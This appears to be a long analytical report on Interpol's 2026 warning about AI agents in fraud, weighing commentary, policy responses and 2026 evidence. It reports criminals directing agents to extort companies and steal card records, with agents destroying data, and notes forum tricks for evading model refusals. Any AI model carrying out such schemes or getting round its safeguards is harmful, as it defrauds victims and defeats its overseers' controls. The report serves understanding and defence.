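On the first day of the Vienna summit, John E. Kaye wrote in The European that Interpol was warning that AI-enhanced scams, sextortion and scam centres were accelerating financial crime "on an industrial scale". His sentence is about fraud in general and does not single out agents. Kaye may have adapted the phrase from Urquiza's "industrialization of fraud". Morocco World News quoted Urquiza's phrase correctly the next day, along with the causes he had named.

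In TechNadu on 17 March, Apostol described how criminals deploy agents, then wrote that scam centres "utilize these advanced tools" to commit digital extortion "on an industrial scale". The tools appear to be agents, although Interpol had not reported that any scam centre used one. The same day, Filip Truță of Bitdefender, which sells security software, used the phrase without reference to agents, applying it to the fraud that prompted a police operation in 72 countries. The operation had dismantled tens of thousands of malicious systems.

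On 23 March 2026, Plenitude Consulting's *INTERPOL published its 2026 Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* listed AI agents under the heading "Industrialisation of fraud" and described them as able to automate whole scams "at scale". Interpol's own account was similar, but it attributed the industrialization to AI in general.

None of these writers predicted that criminals would soon adopt agents on an industrial scale. Apostol implied that scam centres already had, and Plenitude described what agents could do. Interpol's three-to-five-year forecast was about fraud as a whole and did not cover when gangs would adopt agents. But a short news story might put the forecast, the claim about agents and Urquiza's remark about industrialization within a few lines of each other, and a reader could reasonably take them as a single warning.

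### Commentators who thought agents were already at work

Most of the commentary on Interpol's forecast appeared in the second half of March, and much of it repeated Interpol's findings in stronger language or with advice for customers. Few people seem to have published a detailed argument about the forecast in April, though scams were a prominent topic that month. According to TechTarget, MIT Technology Review included "supercharged scams" in its list of ten things that mattered in AI. TechTarget's short description mentions phishing and security bugs but not agents.

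Holland was among those who read the warning as describing what was already happening. He wrote that agents were "already handling the entire campaign lifecycle" without direct human control. He cited Interpol's assessment, which doesn't say this, and Anthropic had said that humans were closely involved in the underlying case. His newsletter is for fraud teams and financial technology companies, and that issue advertised an AI event for the same readers.

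But some of the evidence Holland added from other sources contradicts his claim about agents. He described research by Humanity Research Consultancy on scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos that recruit people to appear on live video calls while deepfake software changes their faces. The video call often comes just before the victim pays, so these gangs were hiring people for the most important conversation. The compounds call these workers "AI models". One applicant, a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who advertised four languages and a year's experience, wanted $7,000 a month.

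Each worker was expected to make around 100 calls a day. Someone who did that six days a week would make roughly 2,600 calls a month, and at the salary the applicant wanted, each call would cost about $2.70. That is a small expense for a gang that hopes to take thousands of dollars from a victim, which may help explain why gangs with access to AI still employ people. However, the salary is only what one applicant asked for, and the real number of calls may be much lower.

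Holland's newsletter also covered research by the security company Group-IB on rented virtual phones that appear to banks as a customer's usual device. Criminals use them to open accounts, build a harmless-looking history, and then sell the accounts for $50 to $200. This trade is industrialized in Urquiza's sense, but it doesn't require an AI agent.

These prices also affect how much agents could increase fraud, because a gang needs accounts to receive the money. If an account took two payments of $2,000 before the bank closed it, even the $200 price would be only 5% of the money received. The need for accounts might then limit fraud less than the number of money mules suggests. The price does not show how many accounts the sellers could supply if many gangs wanted them at once, or how many would pass a bank's checks on a large payment.

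Triveni Singh, a former Indian police officer who specializes in cybercrime, was more alarmed than Holland. In The Mainstream's *Interpol warns of global fraud surge as losses hit $442 billion* (2026), published no later than 26 March, Singh called criminal use of agents "the greatest threat to the public world over". Singh argued that earlier tools needed human intervention, while agents work at a speed and scale that get past traditional security.

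The experiments support Singh on speed and cost. They give less support to the idea that agents get past security, because speed does not help much when a bank holds a suspicious payment for a day. Sending more messages also gives companies more chances to notice a pattern. Singh offered no cases, and the one Interpol cited needed human intervention.

On 20 April the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, added an entry titled *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* to its public monitor of AI incidents. The entry's summary lists autonomous agents among the technologies that criminals "increasingly" use. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a warning not to report it as the OECD's official view. The entry's explanation of why the event counts as an incident describes scammers who used generative AI to impersonate tax officials but doesn't mention agents,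 so the entry is not independent evidence that criminals were using agents.

### BioCatch's later argument

BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection technology to banks, made a fuller case in *The war arrived on schedule*, which appears to be a later article. The article treated Interpol's assessment as confirmation of its author's prediction, made 13 months earlier, that agents would run fraud. It argued that agents attract criminals for the same reason they attract legitimate businesses, because they do more work for less money. Since forecasters expected businesses to adopt agents quickly, it said, people should have expected criminals to move even faster.

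Fadilpašić had used the same comparison in TechRadar to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that agents had not yet proved themselves in legitimate use, so their future in crime was uncertain. The disagreement is partly about how well agents work and partly about whether criminals adopt technology faster than companies do.

There are good reasons to think they might. A company has to apologize and repair the damage if its agent insults a customer or sends a payment to the wrong person, while a fraudster can ignore a failed conversation and start another. Fraudsters also don't need approval from lawyers or data protection officers.

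Other differences slow criminals down. Criminals risk having their AI supplier close their account when it finds out what their agent is doing, as Anthropic did to the extortionist, which legitimate companies do not normally expect. Scam centres can also force people to work for very little, so they save less by replacing them with agents. Squire's experiment suggests that agents can already hold short scam conversations for almost nothing, which supports BioCatch's argument in the case of simple frauds. For romance baiting, the insiders' preference for trafficked workers supports TechRadar's caution, at least until the cost of AI falls further or the police make trafficking harder.

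The BioCatch author also expected agents to help criminals recruit and manage money mules. This matters because gangs need mules' accounts to move stolen money, and agents that only talk to victims wouldn't supply enough of them. Neither Interpol's paragraph on agents nor the extortion case covers mules, so neither can confirm this part of the prediction.

Interpol's agreement is less independent than it looks because Interpol relied on companies' publications for its page about AI. A security company that cites Interpol as confirmation may therefore be repeating the industry's own claims with the authority of the police behind them. The claims may still be true, and security companies do see attacks that nobody else sees. But counting Interpol and its sources separately makes the evidence look broader than it is.

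### A different worry about agents

Hughes and colleagues did their research on criminal forums before Interpol's assessment could have influenced it, but their work was the best evidence available to anyone who thought the warning premature. The University of Edinburgh (2026) contrasted their conclusions with reports from the cybersecurity industry when it announced the study. The researchers thought the most pressing risks came from legitimate organizations adopting poorly secured agents and from companies using AI to produce insecure software. They were less worried about criminals adopting AI tools themselves.

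For example, a company might let an agent read incoming invoices and prepare payments. A criminal who could mislead that agent with a false invoice would not need an agent of their own or even a very convincing email. The company would have given its software the access that a fraudster normally has to get by deceiving an employee. On this view, agents could increase fraud even if scam centres never used them.

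The warning by Hughes and colleagues about companies' agents usefully corrects coverage that discussed only the criminals' agents, but both risks can exist at once. The researchers had good evidence about the ordinary online underground but not about organized gangs. Their warning is also a judgement about where the danger lies, and their search of criminal forums couldn't measure how much fraud companies' agents would cause.

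### Those who turned to defence and regulation

Security companies had an obvious interest in the warning, and some of their evidence was about public concern rather than crime. Truță cited Bitdefender's 2025 survey of consumers in seven countries, in which 37% named sophisticated AI scams as their top concern, ahead of job losses and misinformation. This shows that there is a market for protection, but it is little evidence of how often anyone uses AI to defraud these consumers.

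Rick Swenson, who runs fraud management at TIAA, an American retirement and investment company, gave a more practical account. He was speaking at a security conference, not replying to Interpol, but Holland reported the talk in the same issue of This Week in Fraud. Swenson described an 87-year-old widow who tried to transfer $250,000 to a scammer. TIAA blocked the payment, but she believed the scammer's story more than the company's warnings, so TIAA spent three and a half weeks working with the FBI and others to persuade her to cancel it.

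Swenson argued that a bank usually meets the victim only at the end, after weeks of manipulation it could not see. He wanted telephone companies and government agencies to step in earlier. If agents make those weeks of conversation cheaper, the case for acting earlier becomes stronger. The story also supports keeping the bank's controls, since the block protected the widow's money after persuasion had failed. TIAA was also using AI to look for customers whose answers on the phone sounded as if a scammer had coached them.

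Vixio's *Interpol Highlights AI Fraud Threat as Regulators Focus on Legitimate Use* (2026), published on 1 April, was the most substantial reaction that month. It argued that governments were regulating the wrong side of the problem, because Interpol wanted action against criminals who misuse AI while regulators were mostly writing rules for banks that use it legitimately. Vixio sells regulatory information to companies, so it benefits when they worry about new rules, but its article added to Interpol's assessment by comparing the warning with policies in three countries.

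Vixio thought the White House's policy framework of March 2026 came closest to Interpol's concerns. In it, the White House recognizes the danger of AI-enabled impersonation and asks for legislation against copying people's faces and voices without permission. But the framework is not binding, and it is also meant to promote innovation and stop states from passing their own AI laws. Singapore's financial regulator had worked with 24 industry partners on a toolkit that helps financial companies manage the risks of their own AI, including agents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was considering who should be responsible when an agent acts without direct human supervision.

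Vixio concluded that banks would have to carry most of the burden of defence for now. It recommended Singapore's toolkit as a model, even though it had just said that the toolkit does not directly address criminals' use of AI. It reasoned that a bank with better control of its own systems may notice unusual behaviour sooner. That seems reasonable for attacks on the bank's software, but it is less clear how it would help when a deceived customer logs in normally and sends the money.

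The comparison also makes the gap look larger than it is, because Vixio looked at AI policies, and much of the law that affects fraudsters and banks does not mention AI. Fraud is a crime whether a person or an agent writes the messages. In Britain, banks have had to refund most victims of bank transfer scams since October 2024, which gives them a reason to stop these payments however the scammer persuaded the customer.

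Vixio also wrote that generative and agentic AI let criminals automate everything from finding victims to "laundering proceeds", but Interpol's list of stages ends with the ransom note. The mistake matters particularly for Vixio's readers, because banks have some of their best chances to catch a fraudster when the money moves.

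## What Interpol asked governments and banks to do

None of the recommendations in Interpol's 2026 assessment mentions AI agents. In most of them, Interpol asks police, banks and technology companies to cooperate more closely and act faster, which it would presumably have wanted without AI. But some would work much better than others if agents took over from human scammers. Freezing a bank account would still cost the gang money, but a raid would achieve less because the people it removes would no longer be the ones talking to victims.

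### The Vienna summit

Interpol and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime held the Global Fraud Summit in Vienna on 16 and 17 March. More than 1,300 people attended, and 47 countries and organizations pledged to take specific actions and report on their progress, according to Interpol (2026). The closing statement doesn't list the pledges or set a date for the reports, so outsiders can't easily check whether anyone has kept them.

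The British government gave more detail about one agreement, a partnership between governments and companies, in *Global taskforce launched to hunt down overseas scammers* (2026). The signatories include the G7 countries, Singapore, Meta, Google, Amazon, the dating company Match Group and the International Banking Federation. They promised to share more intelligence and to disrupt scams before they reach victims, which mostly means acting at first contact. A dating company is a useful member because romance baiting often begins on dating apps. An AI agent would also need a profile there, so removing fake profiles would still work, but an agent might replace them faster than a human scammer would.

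### Raids and Operation Shadow Storm

Police regularly shut down scam centres, but their leaders are hard to identify because they hide behind intermediaries and shell companies. Interpol launched a task force, Operation Shadow Storm, with money from Britain's Home Office to find them. Investigators are to pool what they know about the gangs' bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, phone numbers and social media profiles. Police can then freeze the accounts, cut off communications and raid the sites, starting in Southeast Asia.

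Raids mainly affect the stage at which a gang wins victims' trust, because most of the staff work there. Interpol's *58 arrests in global effort to dismantle West African organized crime groups* describes raids on a Johannesburg syndicate that ran romance and investment scams against retirees. Its members worked as "conversion" or "retention" agents and handled different stages of the scam. The job titles suggest that some obtained the first payment and others kept the victim paying. Police arrested 39 people, blocked 257 bank accounts and seized $2.67 million.

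If AI agents had held those conversations, police would have had fewer people to arrest, and any leaders who escaped could have restarted the software elsewhere. A small office with a few computers is also harder to find than a compound with hundreds of workers. But the syndicate would still have needed the bank accounts. Catching the people who control the accounts and the money would probably hurt an automated gang more than arresting its remaining scammers, so Shadow Storm's focus on leaders makes sense if agents spread.

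Raids also free people whom gangs have trafficked, which is a good reason to keep raiding scam centres even if the gangs soon replace the lost workers. In Operation Liberterra III, which targeted human trafficking and migrant smuggling and shut down scam centres in Asia, 119 countries identified 4,414 victims.

Interpol does not appear to have published any results from Shadow Storm by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that Shadow Storm failed, because tracing the owners of shell companies across several countries can take years.

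### New laws, identity checks and shared information

Interpol wants countries to criminalize the malicious use of generative AI for impersonation, voice cloning and related social engineering. Such laws would also apply while the criminal is still winning the victim's trust. They would add little against someone who has taken a victim's money, because the relevant countries already outlaw fraud. They could be more useful against someone who sells cloned voices but never deals with victims, because prosecutors might struggle to charge that person with fraud.

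If an AI agent impersonated someone, the law could still apply to whoever ran it, but the police would have to find that person, often abroad. A narrow law might also miss much romance baiting, because the criminal usually invents a lover instead of copying a real person.

Interpol also recommended updating "know your customer" checks, which banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use to establish who is opening an account. These checks would still matter if AI agents ran the conversations with victims, because a gang would still need accounts in somebody's name to receive and launder the money.

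The checks already have weaknesses. A money mule is a real person with genuine documents, and criminals sell kits of AI-made video and biometric data that may fool a remote check. Interpol therefore also recommends monitoring transactions in real time. A bank that does this might notice that a student's account received $2,000 from each of four strangers and was emptied within minutes, even though the student's passport is genuine.

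Interpol asks for formal arrangements that let banks, phone companies and technology firms share information about fraud, with legal safeguards for personal data. Each sees a different part of a fraud. A phone company may notice one number texting thousands of strangers, while a bank sees several customers paying the same new account. Sharing this information could stop a fraud at first contact or at the moment of payment. It might work better against fraud run by AI agents than against fraud run by people, because a gang that uses agents to contact ten times as many victims leaves more traces for companies to compare.

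Interpol also recommends making fraud simple to report and collecting the reports centrally. This may be the most important recommendation for dealing with agents, although Interpol doesn't present it that way. If agents made small thefts worthwhile, only someone who could search thousands of reports would see that the same gang was behind them.

National anti-scam centres could do that work. On the day it published the assessment, Interpol also issued guidelines for setting them up. The guidelines summarize approaches that police forces have used successfully to detect and break up scam networks. But they are only advice, and a centre's usefulness will depend on whether its government pays for enough staff and banks answer its requests quickly.

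Interpol also recommends public warnings with practical examples, such as cloned voices and fake investment apps, despite its doubtful claim that such warnings have largely stopped working.

### How I-GRIP stops a payment

Police use I-GRIP after a victim has paid. It lets them quickly ask another country to trace and block the payment, whether in ordinary currency or cryptocurrency. Interpol passes on the request, but authorities in the country that received the money have to act on it.

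The Singapore company sent $42.3 million to Timor-Leste in July 2024 after receiving an email that appeared to come from a supplier. The criminals had disguised their account as the supplier's. Interpol then activated I-GRIP so that authorities in both countries could trace the money together. Timor-Leste intercepted $39 million, or 92% of it, then arrested seven suspects and recovered another $2 million, which left about $1.3 million missing.

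Interpol had tested the mechanism in 2022 under another name, the Anti-Money Laundering Rapid Response Protocol. In one early case, Interpol's bureaus in Manchester and Dublin traced and seized about €1.2 million stolen through email scams in Ireland. The victim got all of it back, according to an Interpol statement republished by Caribbean News Global.

Both cases involved business email fraud, which suits I-GRIP because a company that pays a false supplier usually soon learns that the real one hasn't been paid. A victim of romance baiting, however, may trust the criminal for months, and the gang has probably laundered the first payments by the time the victim reports the fraud.

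I-GRIP would work the same way if an agent had written the emails, because the money still has to arrive somewhere. But agents could make it less effective by keeping victims convinced for longer than a human scammer could, which would give launderers more time to move the money.

Small thefts are harder to pursue through I-GRIP. Interpol counted more than 1,000 requests a year in 2024 and 2025, roughly three a day from its 196 member countries. That may be enough to pursue large corporate losses, but it is far too few to deal with a gang that takes $200 from each of thousands of people. Police would need to automate much of the process, and banks would have to stop most such payments without waiting for a request from abroad.

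### How much money the police recover

In July 2026 Interpol announced the results of Operation First Light 2026. Police in 97 countries and territories arrested 5,811 people, intercepted $293 million and identified more than 142,000 victims, according to Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). China's Ministry of Public Security provided funding for the operation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese-Funded Interpol Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 5,800 Arrests* (2026).

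The operation ran from 15 January to 30 April and targeted social engineering scams and the laundering of their proceeds. It began two months before the assessment appeared, so it was not a response to the warning about agents.

An operation with the same name in 2024 involved 61 countries, 3,950 arrests and $257 million in seized assets, according to Interpol's *USD 257 million seized in global police crackdown against online scams* (2024). By 2026, arrests had risen by 47%, but money had risen by only 14%. Blocked bank accounts grew much faster, from 6,745 to the 31,014 reported in The Block's *INTERPOL-led global fraud crackdown arrests over 5,800, uncovers crypto laundering network* (2026). Gangs may be spreading their money over more accounts, which would make each one less valuable to block. But more countries took part in 2026, and they may not have counted accounts in the same way.

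How successful these recoveries look depends heavily on the losses one compares them with:

| Case or operation | Money recovered or intercepted | Losses used for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore case, 2024 | $41 million | $42.3 million that the company sent | 97% |
| Operation Red Card 2.0, December 2025 to January 2026 | $4.3 million | $45 million linked to the scams that police exposed | 10% |
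| Operation First Light 2026 | $293 million | $442 billion, the survey estimate of a year's losses | 0.07% |

The Singapore case was a record recovery, so it shows what is possible when everything goes well. Red Card 2.0 is probably a better guide to what police recover in the cases they investigate, because the amounts lost and recovered concern the same scams. Interpol's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026) gives these figures for an eight-week operation in 16 African countries. Results may be quite different elsewhere, and some losses may date from long before the operation.

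The comparison for First Light is the weakest. It compares three and a half months of one operation with a rough estimate of a year's losses. At the same pace for a full year, police would still have intercepted only about $1 billion, or 0.2% of the estimate. But the estimate leaves out businesses, which First Light also tried to protect, and banks recover money in many cases that never involve Interpol. The share of stolen money that victims get back must be higher than 0.07%, but we can't tell from these figures how much higher.

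Recovering a larger share would reduce any gang's income, but it would be less likely to put a gang that uses agents out of business, because that gang has lower costs to cover. In the earlier invented example, each paying victim sends $2,000, and mules and launderers keep 40% of whatever the banks don't stop. Conversations cost $400 per paying victim with human workers and $40 with agents. The gang with human workers would break even if banks stopped or recovered two-thirds of the money, while the gang with agents would break even if they stopped or recovered almost 97%.

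Stopping payments still helps, because victims get their money back. But banks should probably also try to close the accounts gangs use for these payments, since an automated gang is likely to run short of accounts.

### What the General Assembly decided in Hong Kong

Police chiefs and ministers from about 160 countries met in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December 2026 for Interpol's General Assembly, its highest decision-making body. They voted unanimously to make permanent the Silver Notice, an alert for tracing criminal assets. The notice is used after laundering, when the proceeds may already have been spent on a house or a car.

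The pilot scheme had modest results. Countries issued more than 300 Silver Notices and Diffusions in nearly two years, concerning assets worth $2.5 billion, according to *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Leung's *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders* (Associated Press, 2026) put the assets that police had traced or identified at just over $55 million, about 2% of that amount. Tracing an asset is only a first step towards confiscating it. Urquiza said that 99% of criminal assets, across all types of crime, remain unrecovered.

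AI agents would make little difference to a Silver Notice, because an asset such as a house still has to have an owner. They could make money harder to trace by helping launderers split and disguise payments, but nobody has tested whether they can do this.

The assembly also approved a cooperation agreement with the European Union to improve information exchange, according to Interpol (2026). On the last day, delegates adopted a resolution on crime and terrorism that use AI. It recommended that countries share more intelligence, improve their police forces' technical skills with Interpol's help, and work with technology companies and AI developers to detect these crimes, according to *香江畔共绘全球安全“同心圆”*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Xi and Xiao, 2026).

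The mention of AI developers goes further than the March assessment, which recommended cooperation with technology companies in general. The addition is sensible because Anthropic's investigators discovered the extortion campaign that Interpol used as its example of a criminal agent.

Jetton told reporters at the assembly that he expected fraud to increase as AI spread, according to the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily's *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪* (2026). He said the proposed measures included operations aimed specifically at crime that AI makes easier. Police had already used an AI system developed in Hong Kong to help block phishing and other fake websites during the international operation Rapidstrike. Blocking a site, whether a person or an agent built it, can stop a fraud before the victim enters a password or pays. But if agents can put up a new site within minutes, police will have to find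 and block sites just as quickly.

AI developers can intervene at any stage of a crime that uses their service, by closing the criminal's account and passing what they know to the police. They have much less control over a model that a gang has downloaded and runs on its own computers, because no company can see the conversations or switch the agent off.

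## Evidence of AI agents in real fraud, May to December 2026

Evidence from the rest of 2026 can show whether criminals had started to use agents in the way Interpol said was possible, but it can't settle Interpol's forecast, which runs to at least 2029. In some cases, a person runs the fraud and uses AI for single tasks, such as cloning a voice. In others, a person directs an agent that carries out many of the steps, as in the 2025 extortion case. Interpol described a more autonomous agent that runs the whole scheme, from choosing the victims to getting the money, without anyone stepping in.

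### What American victims told the FBI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025, published in April 2026. It received 22,364, with losses of more than $893 million, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Reported losses from all online crime rose by 26% to $20.9 billion, after rising by a third the year before. These losses all predate Interpol's warning, so they can only serve as a baseline for its forecast.

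Online fraud made up about 453,000 of the complaints and $17.7 billion of the losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AI-related complaints and their losses each equal about 5% of those figures, so the average loss was nearly the same, at about $39,900 per AI-related complaint and $39,100 per online fraud complaint of any kind.

This and Chainalysis's finding that scams linked to AI sellers take in 4.5 times as much can both be true, because Chainalysis compared the takings of whole operations, while the FBI's figures are for individual victims. A gang could use AI to reach many more people and still take the usual amount from each.

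The 5% mostly measures how often victims notice AI, because the FBI finds these complaints through victims' statements and the keywords they use. Shadow AI Watch reports that the FBI told The Register the true number could be higher. It almost certainly is, because the scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used AI routinely, and a victim who receives a well-written message has little reason to mention AI.

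Counting by keyword can also overstate the use of AI. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" platform would probably mention AI even if the criminals had used none. Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so the overstatement could be large.

KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the FBI's examples of how scammers use AI: fake social media profiles, cloned voices, identity documents, and videos of public figures or relatives. Producing each of these is a single task. An agent might have produced some of them as part of a longer scheme, but the victim would see only the video or hear only the voice.

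### Interpol's survey of Asia and the South Pacific

On 17 June Interpol (2026) published a survey of 18 countries in Asia and the South Pacific. A third of them had recorded more than 10,000 cases of scams such as phishing. Interpol did not publicly name the countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI driving ‘more elaborate and deceptive’ cyberfraud in Asia*. This makes the figure hard to interpret, because 10,000 cases would be very few for India but an enormous number for Fiji.

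The survey covers January 2024 to March 2025, so it ends a year before Interpol's warning and about three months before Anthropic identified the extortion case. The main figure on AI is a 600% rise in discussion of deepfakes on criminal forums and Telegram channels between February and June 2024, but this doesn't measure how often criminals used deepfakes.

In the announcement, Jetton said criminals were using AI, rented ransomware and social engineering "on an industrial scale", a phrase that does not appear in Interpol's March assessment. Two days later he was more measured, saying in CNA's *AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol's cybercrime chief* (2026) that AI was "not necessarily creating brand new crime types" but was increasing the scale, scope and efficiency of existing ones. The two remarks are compatible, because an old type of fraud can still grow to an industrial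 scale, but neither is about AI agents.

### How Interpol arrived at 55% in Africa

On 3 August Interpol (2026) announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa. This looks like much stronger evidence, and the press treated it that way. *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026), by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reported that AI "now powers" more than half of cybercrimes.

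According to Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, the figure comes from a survey that asked member countries how often their cybercrime cases involved AI, with answers from "never" to "frequently". Interpol added the results for "occasionally" (47%) and "frequently" (8%), and does not seem to have counted crimes.

Thirty-six countries replied. Seventeen of 36 is 47%, and three of 36 is 8%, so the 55% is almost certainly a share of countries. It means that officials in 20 countries saw AI at least occasionally. (Twenty of 36 is really 56%, but adding the two rounded figures gives 55%.)

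The share of crimes that involved AI could be very different. It would be about 5% if "occasionally" meant one case in 20, "frequently" meant one in three, the other 16 countries saw no AI, and every country had the same number of cases. The real share may well be higher, but the survey can't show what it is.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with Interpol's statement that in 2025 AI became "the core operational driver of cybercrime in Africa", because only three countries reported seeing it frequently. But according to the same survey, only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Officers without that knowledge could overlook AI in many cases, or assume that any polished scam involved it.

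Interpol's wording, AI "in some capacity", would cover anything from an agent that ran a whole fraud to a criminal who used a chatbot to correct one email. In the report's chapter on AI, agents appear only in a diagram by the security company TrendAI, which shows how criminals could organize separate agents for reconnaissance, phishing and fraud under a common planner. Interpol does not connect the diagram to a case.

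The chapter's closest example of autonomous malware is PromptLock, ransomware that uses generative AI to write and adapt its own code. Interpol first calls it an emerging strain, but a few pages later describes it as a concept created in academia. Interpol thinks criminals will eventually use something similar, which is a reasonable prediction but not evidence that they already have.

Interpol's announcement also lists 600,000 detected sextortion attempts among AI-enabled threats. Most came from an ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that sent threatening emails in bulk. Criminals automated this kind of blackmail long before agents existed. A faked video of a prominent Ugandan promoting an investment scheme is a better example of AI in fraud. It led to losses of more than $2 million. The scammers used AI for one important task, borrowing a famous person's credibility.

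Jetton said in August that AI was "automating every stage of a cyberattack", from reconnaissance to extortion. This may be true even if no agent has ever carried out a whole attack, because different gangs might automate different stages while people still run each crime. For example, one gang might use AI to write phishing emails and another to sort stolen files.

### What Interpol's officials emphasized in October

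Bjørn Watne, Interpol's chief information security officer, spoke to CNBC at a technology conference in Singapore on 1 October. He said AI mainly added speed and scale to existing techniques, according to RYT9's Thai report on the interview, *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น*. Scammers could approach many victims at once, and better translation and digital identities made the scammers harder to recognize.

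Watne was also particularly worried about agents, because an agent acting for a legitimate user can do more damage by making a mistake than a chatbot can by giving a wrong answer, especially if the agent controls a car or another machine. Watne did not present this as an assessment of crime, and a chief information security officer mostly protects the organization's own systems. Still, when a senior Interpol official raised the dangers of agents half a year after the warning, the official talked about accidents rather than fraud.

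Interpol (2026) launched a public campaign about deepfakes on 18 October. It used AI to make three short videos that show how scammers imitate friends, colleagues and relatives. Deepfakes are a sensible subject for a public warning because people can learn to call a relative back, but they can do little about how a gang organizes its work.

### What criminals discuss among themselves

Criminals know more than their victims about the tools used in a crime, and some discuss those tools on forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas, whose team includes the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, describe two possible futures to compare with these discussions. In the first, the Stand-Alone Complex, someone sells software that does the work of a criminal gang, and a buyer could leave it running and collect the income. In the second, Vibercrime, AI helps criminals write code and do routine tasks, but the business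 of crime stays much the same.

Interpol's claim about agents resembles the idea of a packaged gang. Yet in nearly 98,000 forum threads up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents for the logistics of cybercrime, and nobody selling AI services to set up servers or turn stolen money into cash. They did not rule out that some criminals used agents for this, but they would have expected a market, or at least some shared guides, by then.

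In spring 2025, a forum user described the closest thing to a fraud agent. The user had seen others give an AI model a false profile with photographs and videos, then let it answer messages by itself. The user said a complicated question was enough to expose it. Newer models would probably cope better, as the AI in Gressel and colleagues' experiment did. But answering messages is only one stage of the fraud, and somebody still had to set up the account and collect the money.

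One reason for slow adoption, judging by the forums, is that tricks for getting round the refusals of mainstream models usually stopped working within days or a week. Some users turned to models they could run on their own computers, but these were slower and generally worse. Refusals may be less of an obstacle for simple frauds, since most of the models in Squire's experiment rarely refused.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which increased the sample from 97,895 threads to 175,290. The last seven months added about 11,000 threads a month, roughly four times the earlier rate. Interest in AI had probably grown a great deal, but the search terms included words as general as "model" and "prompt", and a thread that mentions AI may have nothing to do with agents. The researchers still describe AI as intensifying the existing trade in criminal services.

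Schneier (2026), in *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*, reproduced the abstract of a study with similar findings, based on more than 160 forum conversations over seven months. The criminals were increasingly curious about AI, but they doubted that it worked well and worried about how it would affect their business and their own security.

Researchers at the security company Sophos found that AI-powered hacking kits were commonly offered on underground markets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*. Advertisements are poor evidence that the kits work, though. People claiming to be the developers of one much-publicized criminal chatbot admitted to forum users that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Some criminals also feared for their jobs, but a chatbot can replace someone who writes phishing emails without any agent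 being involved.

### One operator and 600,000 card records

The best-documented new case involving agents became public in September. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a single operator used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, broke into 27 organizations and stole over 600,000 credit card records. BriefTea's *AI agents steal 600,000 credit cards from 27 companies* reports that the campaign began in July and that the research firm Gambit Security uncovered it.

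The operator appears to have supervised the agents closely, although BriefTea calls them autonomous. *One Operator, 1,951 Prompts, 600,000 Card Records* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the operator gave 1,951 instructions in five days, or about one every two and a half minutes if they worked 16 hours a day. If the count covers all 27 break-ins, it averages about 72 instructions for each organization. However, some of the instructions may have been as short as "continue", and an agent can do a lot of work between two instructions.

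A person was still in charge, but scanning cost only about $25 per company. If the operator paid that for 100 attacks, the total was $2,500, or less than half a cent per stolen record. The operator's own time would have cost far more. The agents also destroyed data as a side effect, so a badly supervised agent can harm victims more than a careful human thief would.

As with the extortion case, it is debatable whether this was fraud. A stolen card record earns nothing until someone buys goods with it or sells it to someone who will, and the bank may cancel the card first. The agents very cheaply supplied card records that could be used for fraud, but the reports do not describe them spending or hiding the money.

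### Claims that nobody was steering

Two other reports suggest less human involvement. Cisco, which sells network and security products, describes a trend in which people go from supervising attacks to having no part in carrying them out. As an example of the last stage, Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* cites a July 2026 attack, reported by the security company Sysdig, in which AI did all of the execution.

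"Execution" is an important qualification, because a person may still have chosen the target, set up the agent and decided what to do with the results. This cyberattack is good evidence that an agent can complete a technical operation alone, but that ability is of little use in a romance scam.

In December, Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reported in its headline that AI had stolen 185,000 cards in seconds. It says criminals used autonomous tools to take card details from payment platforms. The article may describe a separate campaign or be a later account of the one Gambit found. If one instruction was enough, the agent was much more independent than the one that needed 1,951. But a single instruction can set off an attack that somebody spent weeks preparing, so the speed of the theft doesn't show how much human work came before it.

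A case in India is closer to ordinary fraud because it involved payments. In November the country's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned that attackers with AI assistance were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorized payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). "AI-assisted" could mean that a person used a chatbot to write a convincing request or that an agent worked its way through a company's payment system, and these would require quite different defences.

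### Sorting the evidence

The table sorts the main cases and figures by how much the AI did. It includes Anthropic's September 2026 account of criminals who had AI do much of the work of breaking into companies.

| Evidence | How criminals used AI | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Faked video of a prominent Ugandan | Single task | AI supplied the video that promoted the scheme |
| AI-related complaints to the FBI for 2025 | Mostly single tasks, as far as victims could tell | The FBI's examples are profiles, voices, documents and videos |
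| Romance-scam messages described on a forum, 2025 | An agent or chatbot for one stage | People set up the profile and supplied the pictures |
| Data extortion described by Anthropic, September 2026 | Agents directed by people | People set the targets and reviewed the stolen data |
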